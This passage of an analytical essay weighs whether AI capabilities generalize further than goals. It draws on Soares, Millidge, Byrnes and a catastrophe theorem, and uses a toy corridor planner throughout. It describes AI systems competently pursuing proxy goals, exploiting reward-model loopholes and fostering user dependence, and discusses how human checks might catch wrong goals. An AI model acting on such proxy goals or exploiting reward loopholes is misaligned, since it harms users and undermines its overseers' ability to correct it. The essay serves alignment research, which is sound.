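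Soares explains the difference between skills and goals by comparing general competence to a well that pulls systems in. Many kinds of training teach the same lessons about how to think accurately and usefully, and those lessons rest on a simple logical structure, much as the laws of arithmetic underlie every case of counting apples. Almost any training therefore pulls a system toward general competence. But the well has "a free parameter", which is what the system optimizes for, and nothing pulls that parameter toward the designers' goal with comparable strength. A planner such as PlaNet literally has such a parameter, since its search works the same way for any reward model.

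"Capabilities generalize further than goals" can mean at least three things, which need different evidence:

- *Possibility*: some shifts leave a system's skills intact and break its goal.
- *Prevalence*: most of the shifts that systems meet in realistic use do this.
- *Growth*: the gap between skill and goal widens as systems become more capable.

Soares holds the growth reading. He predicts that systems will score increasingly well on alignment tests before their skills improve sharply, and he thinks these scores will create a false sense of security.

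### The argument in four premises

The case for competent proxy pursuit needs all of the following to be true:

1. A proxy goal fits the training data.
2. Training selects the proxy.
3. Deployment separates the proxy from the intended goal.
4. The same shift leaves the system's skills intact.

The claim that a proxy can fit the training data has the firmest support, which comes from the first theorem of Abdel Sadek and colleagues. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar point about neural networks in general. Two networks can perform equally well on the training set but compute their outputs in essentially different ways, and therefore generalize differently. However, a policy that moves at random in the rare levels that distinguish the proxy from the intended goal also passes training.

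*Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well*, an essay written at the AI company Goodfire, argues that a proxy often fits the training data better than the intended goal does. Real training environments contain wrong labels, bugs and unforeseen strategies. A system with exactly the right values would miss some of the reward, for instance by disagreeing with a grader who likes flattery, and a system with slightly different values would outscore it. In the corridor, suppose that 1% of the training episodes put the coin outside cell 10, but a bug still gives the reward at cell 10. *Go to the coin* earns nothing in those episodes and *go right* earns the full reward, so more training only strengthens the wrong policy. However, the fault here is in the reward, and the agent has generalized correctly from the rewards it received.

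The premise that training selects the proxy draws on the free energy formula of Elliott and colleagues, which favors the proxy only if it is simpler *for the network*. In language models, Soligo and colleagues found in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (2026) that a generally misaligned solution reached a lower loss than a narrow one and held up better under perturbation. But a preference for general solutions could also help designers. If "be a decent assistant" is easier to learn than a long list of special cases, the same bias would also spread good behavior.

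No theorem establishes how often the proxy and the goal diverge in deployment. Abdel Sadek and colleagues take β, the share of deployment levels that distinguish the two, as given. The reasons to expect a high β come from outside the formal models. Soares argues that a system working far beyond its training gains options that training never offered, much as humans gained condoms after evolving without them. But developers choose where to deploy a system and can retrain it when they notice a problem, so β depends partly on their decisions.

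The only premise that separates a prediction of competent proxy pursuit from one of incoherent failure is that skills survive the distribution shift. The simulation lemma supports this premise for planners, provided their predictions remain accurate in the new states. The main objection comes from behavior cloning, where a system trained only on narrow demonstrations may be unable to recover after one mistake.

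All four premises must hold for the same system and the same shift. If each premise has an 80% probability given the ones before it, the probability that all four hold is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. This matters a lot for the prevalence reading but hardly at all for the possibility reading, which needs only one case.

### What each observation corrects

None of this explains why capabilities should, as a rule, generalize further than goals. The best argument for an asymmetry is that an agent gets more feedback on its transition model than on its reward model. Whatever goal it pursues, it can check its transition model against the result of each move. It can correct its reward model only where the proxy and the intended goal differ, and only if it learns the intended reward there.

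*Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* gives the example of a model that has learned a false rule from its training data, that the answer to a logarithm problem almost always starts with a 2. When the model later uses such an answer to simulate a bridge in a storm, the simulation goes wrong, and the model can find the error. If flawed training in kindness has also taught the model to make people psychologically dependent on it, the model may notice this desire, but it will judge the desire by the values it already has. It might decide to drop either the desire for dependence or the kindness. Similarly, someone whose adrenaline spikes during a math test tries to calm down because the spike makes passing harder, but few people see their use of contraception as a fault to correct.

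In the version of the corridor where 1% of the training episodes put the coin outside cell 10, an error about what a step right does in cell 5 shows up in about 60% of episodes, because the agent takes that step whenever it starts in cell 5 or further left. If the agent has mistaken the right-hand end for the goal, that error shows up in only 1% of episodes, and in the original corridor it never does. The agent needs only one bit of information to choose between "the coin" and "the right-hand end", far less than it needs to learn how the floor works in every cell, but the original training doesn't supply that bit.

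The difference becomes sharper after training. Suppose two planners start in cell 5 and the coin is in cell 2. One has the right goal but has never stepped left, and it wrongly predicts that stepping left would leave it in place. The other predicts every move correctly, but its reward model assigns reward to the right-hand end. The table shows each planner's intended return in the first episode, depending on what it can learn from.

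| Planner | Learns nothing new | Learns from its moves | Learns from its moves and rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right goal, wrong about left steps | 0.28 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Wrong goal, right about every step | 0 | 0 | 0.28 |

The planner with the right goal can't find a plan that reaches the coin, so it moves at random. Once it steps left, it learns that left steps work (assuming it generalizes from one cell to the others) and walks to the coin. The other planner predicts all its moves correctly, so learning from them doesn't change its behavior. It improves only if the environment also reports the true reward. It then reaches cell 10, gets nothing, and, if the coin is the only other goal it considers possible, walks back to cell 2. From the next episode on, it would earn the full 0.81.

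The last column depends on two things that an AI system in use may lack. Something must report the intended reward, and the agent must treat its reward model as a guess about that reward and revise it when the two disagree. The Goodfire essay allows that a model could come to want the values its trainers wanted it to have. But training would first have to instill that desire cleanly enough for it to dominate the model's other desires.

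### When the asymmetry fails

Skills can lose their head start when the dynamics change. Suppose the coin is in cell 10 as usual, but the controls are swapped. A planner with the right goal and a fixed transition model walks from cell 5 to cell 0 and stays there, however many correct observations it made before the swap. A planner that keeps learning discovers the swap on its first step and earns 0.53, against a best possible 0.66. If cell 4 were a pit, though, that first step would be fatal. So the feedback argument mostly concerns how fast an agent recovers, and it assumes that the agent keeps learning and survives its first mistakes.

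Skills can also depend on the trained goal. The planner that had never stepped left is an example, because going to cell 10 never required it. Every observed transition corrects the transition model, but the goal determines which transitions the agent observes, and an agent that always heads right learns little about the left half of the corridor. The fixed rule *go right* has no transition model to correct. Its only skill is one action, so nobody could redirect it to a coin on the left without teaching it something new.

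Finally, data about the goal may be plentiful. In the maze experiments, a small minority of distinguishing levels was enough for ordinary training to find the intended goal, even though those levels supplied much less information about the goal than about walls. An agent needs only enough data to distinguish the intended goal from the other candidates, which may be little if there are few of them. Pre-training on human writing probably gives language models a great deal of information about what people want, and the argument for the opposite claim starts from this point.

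### Judging outcomes and bringing them about

Beren Millidge argues against this claim in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024). A paper on training language models with human feedback prompted the essay by conjecturing in passing that the reward model, which scores answers, usually generalizes better than the policy, which produces them. Millidge thinks this holds broadly, because judging outcomes is easier than achieving them.

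Some practical evidence comes from reward models, which are often only a small network, or even a single linear layer, on top of a large one. This suggests that judgment takes few additional parameters once a network represents the relevant concepts, but it doesn't show that the added part uses the right concept. In the corridor, a reward model that rewards reaching the right-hand end is no larger than one that rewards reaching the coin.

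Millidge also points out that uncertainty is easier to handle in judging than in acting. A system unsure how good something is can assume it is bad and will generally do fine, whereas a system unsure how to achieve something has to handle the uncertainty in precisely the right way. Suppose the corridor planner gives a reward of 0 to every state unlike those in training. When the coin moves, all the states are unfamiliar and all plans score 0, so the planner wanders at random instead of going to cell 10. Caution has replaced competent proxy pursuit with incoherent failure, which would be an improvement if cell 10 were dangerous. But this requires the planner to recognize that the states are unfamiliar. A reward model that ignores the coin's position would treat cell 5 as familiar even after the coin moved.

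The more theoretical argument is that checking is easier than generating, as it is easier to verify a proof than to find one. Human experience seems to support this. Millidge thinks few of our problems come from mistaking bad situations for good ones, and young children know what they want, even in new situations, long before they can get it. However, a child who wants sweets in every new shop has a goal that generalizes well by the child's standards but badly by the parents', and Soares's claim is about whether a system pursues what its designers want.

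The two sides are therefore partly talking about different things. A planner could hold information about human values in its transition model, which predicts what people will approve of, or in its reward model, which ranks its plans. An agent in the corridor might predict perfectly that its designers will be disappointed to find it in cell 10, and go there anyway. Soares makes the same distinction when he says that language models' skill at moral questions is not much evidence either way. Chimpanzees learn from human cues more easily than squirrels do, but he sees no reason to think this would make enhanced chimpanzees more likely to give up their hunger drives once they understood evolution.

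Millidge accepts part of this. Making a planner plan for a given set of values is trivial, according to the essay, but Millidge is unsure how to instill values in a system that combines planning with habits learned by trial and error. Millidge also warns that a policy trained hard against a reward model may find the reward model's mistakes, especially if the policy is much more powerful.

Still, a goal sometimes transfers when a skill does not. The planner that hadn't learned to step left had the right destination. Some of the investment agents that Menon and colleagues tested identified the right goal but failed to carry it out. People can also firmly oppose the creation of an engineered plague without knowing how to make one, so preferences can extend further than abilities. If a system has learned those preferences and acts on them, its alignment could extend further than its skills.

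### How much the system does on its own

Byrnes, whose 2025 review presents both arguments, thinks the disagreement depends largely on how autonomous the system is. An AI system that did science by itself, producing ideas, selecting the ones that hold up and building on them, would keep changing its own situation. Each discovery would give it options and ideas that its training didn't contain. Its skills would survive these shifts because it could keep testing its beliefs and plans against the world, but it would have no similar test of which outcomes are good. But if people take part in nearly every step, they can give feedback on each new option as it appears.

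That makes the optimists' view reasonable for AI systems that people use as tools, and Byrnes suspects that many optimists have such systems in mind. He expects developers to move beyond them and leans toward pessimism. He also judged that the public models of the time didn't run the whole cycle on their own to any significant degree, so their good behavior was weak evidence about systems that would.

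Byrnes finds evolution a poor analogy because its way of learning differs too much from AI training. He replaces it with an imaginary designer who gives early humans their drives, leaves for 100,000 years, and returns to find them taking drugs to suppress their appetite and exploring video games instead of landscapes. It is unclear whether she should be pleased, but she would certainly be surprised. Unlike her, AI developers can supervise their systems during use, which Byrnes regards as an important difference.

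A rough calculation shows how much the rate of human checking could matter. Suppose an agent has a wrong goal, people check a random 5% of the situations in which this makes a difference, and a single check is enough to find and fix the fault. The probability that the wrong goal remains is 0.95¹⁰, or 60%, after ten such situations and 8% after fifty. If people check half the situations, the probability is only 0.1% after ten. The agent's mistakes about how the world works can be corrected without such checks. Whether the goal is corrected as quickly as the skills improve depends on how quickly new situations arrive compared with how quickly people can judge them.

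The calculation assumes that the people checking can recognize a mistake and that the damage is reversible. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* holds that people can still understand what current models do by reviewing it directly, and that models need to behave well for the right reasons because of situations where such review is impossible. *Giving AIs safe motivations* says the central difficulty is that nobody can safely and directly test whether an advanced system's motivations are right. If a wrong goal would do irreversible harm in the decisive situations, the reward model is corrected only after the harm.

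### What a theorem about catastrophe adds

In the first section's example with a penalty at cell 10, the competent policy did more damage than the random one. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proves a general result of this kind for rewards that depend only on outcomes and not on how the agent brings them about. The designer has a true reward function, and the agent receives a proxy for it, fixed in advance. The agent then learns how the environment works and chooses the policy that earns the most proxy reward.

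They define catastrophe with two reference points. The *contemporary value* is the best expected true reward that a policy can earn without any information about the environment or the designer's preferences. An untrained robot, for example, falls over and lies there. The *primordial value* is the best expected true reward when a highly capable agent maximizes a reward function unrelated to the designer's. Such an agent might rearrange the world completely, so this value can be much lower than the contemporary value. Performance is catastrophic if it falls below a threshold T between the two.

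Theorem 1 limits how little the proxy can tell the agent about the true reward if the agent is to avoid catastrophe:

information in the proxy ≥ (1/p) × D

Here p is the *attainability* of the most attainable outcome, meaning the probability that a capable agent trying to produce that exact outcome would succeed, averaged over the possible environments. D measures how far the threshold lies above the primordial level. Writing v for the primordial value plus half its standard deviation, it is

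D = T log₂(T/v) + (1 − T) log₂((1 − T)/(1 − v))

The factor 1/p arises because any one safe outcome may turn out to be unattainable, so the designer needs to name a long list of alternatives.

If T is 0.5, v is 0.01 and p is one in a million, then D is 2.3 bits and the proxy must carry about 2.3 million bits. That is less than 300 kilobytes, which is not prohibitive. Marklund and colleagues consider far more extreme numbers. In their example of a coding agent, an outcome is the entire future record of prompts, data and logs, so specifying one outcome might take terabytes, and the designer might need to specify millions or billions.

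The result also assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one outcome is good gives no information about the others. This is the opposite of Millidge's view that human values are relatively simple. Theorem 2 relaxes the assumption by sorting outcomes into known groups and giving every outcome in a group the same reward. The result then depends on how attainable a group is. Marklund and colleagues argue that a group needn't be more attainable than a single outcome, because similar outcomes are about equally attainable.

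The result depends heavily on that step. Suppose a group contains a million outcomes, each attainable with a probability of one in a million, independently of the others. The agent can then reach at least one of them with a probability of 63%, and in the example above the requirement falls from 2.3 million bits to less than 4. Keeping the power on is much easier than producing any particular hour-by-hour record of the power staying on. The theorem is therefore a much more serious warning when small differences between outcomes decide whether they are safe than when large groups of outcomes are equally good.

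Their Theorem 3 concerns agents with limited capabilities. For any amount of information, however small, there is a proxy that carries no more than that amount and improves on the contemporary value, provided the agent's optimization is weak enough and some of the best uninformed policies are better than others. In an invented example, the same proxy can be useful at first and disastrous later. An agent chooses among 1,000 plans, picking each with probability proportional to e raised to λ times its proxy reward, where λ is the strength of the agent's optimization.

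| Plans | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 600 idle plans | 0 | 0 |
| 399 useful plans | 1 | 1 |
| 1 plan that exploits a loophole | 2 | −10 |

With λ = 0 the agent picks at random and earns 0.39 on average. The average rises to 0.60 at λ = 1 and 0.67 at λ = 2, so a tester who stopped there would have seen only improvement. It then falls to 0.44 at λ = 3 and −0.32 at λ = 4, and with unlimited optimization it is −10.

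This result bears on how bad the consequences of competent proxy pursuit would be, and explains why random behavior can be comparatively safe, but it doesn't bear on how likely such pursuit is. The model assumes that the agent maximizes the proxy with full knowledge of its environment, and it contains no shift from training to deployment that could make the agent lose its skills. The designer also gives the agent the proxy, so the result concerns misspecified rewards and not a wrong goal learned from correct ones. Marklund and colleagues note that developers often stop training early and deploy a system with fixed parameters, which doesn't explicitly optimize an objective in use. They leave when these systems are safe to future research.

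### How far each reading holds

The possibility reading is correct, since agents in several games have stayed competent while pursuing the wrong goal. But a shift can also break the skill and leave the goal intact, as swapping the controls in the corridor does, so the possibility reading alone doesn't justify the word "further".

There is very little evidence for or against the prevalence reading. The high rates of proxy pursuit in mazes and platform games partly reflect how researchers designed the tests. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* suggests that trained alignment can be shallow. An extra stage of training on documents meant to influence a model's alignment affected its behavior in tests close to the training distribution, but the effect faded further away. In more realistic chat and agent tests, training on aligned documents gave about the same scores as training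 on misaligned ones. These are early results for one way of shaping alignment, and a training effect that fades isn't the same as pursuit of a different goal. The formal models establish only that the prevalence reading holds if most shifts affect what the true reward depends on and few affect what the results of actions depend on.

The growth reading has the best argument but the least direct evidence. Better predictions help a planner pursue its goal but don't correct the goal. If a system plans toward a stable goal and learns from its own experience, and people don't correct its goal at a similar pace, its skills should improve faster than its goal. The argument is weaker if the system better understands what people want as it becomes more capable, and training makes it act on that understanding. It is also weaker if the system has no single stable goal, as seems true of language models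 so far.

Soares concedes that most of the early evidence he expects is evidence we already have, so people who doubt him now will probably go on doubting until it is too late. He says a technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind, and so might seeing systems pass certain levels of capability without a sharp turn, though he can't specify those levels in advance. The growth reading is therefore a reasonable forecast for systems that learn mostly on their own, but it is not an observed trend. The feedback argument gives much less reason to expect it for systems whose decisions people still review one by one.
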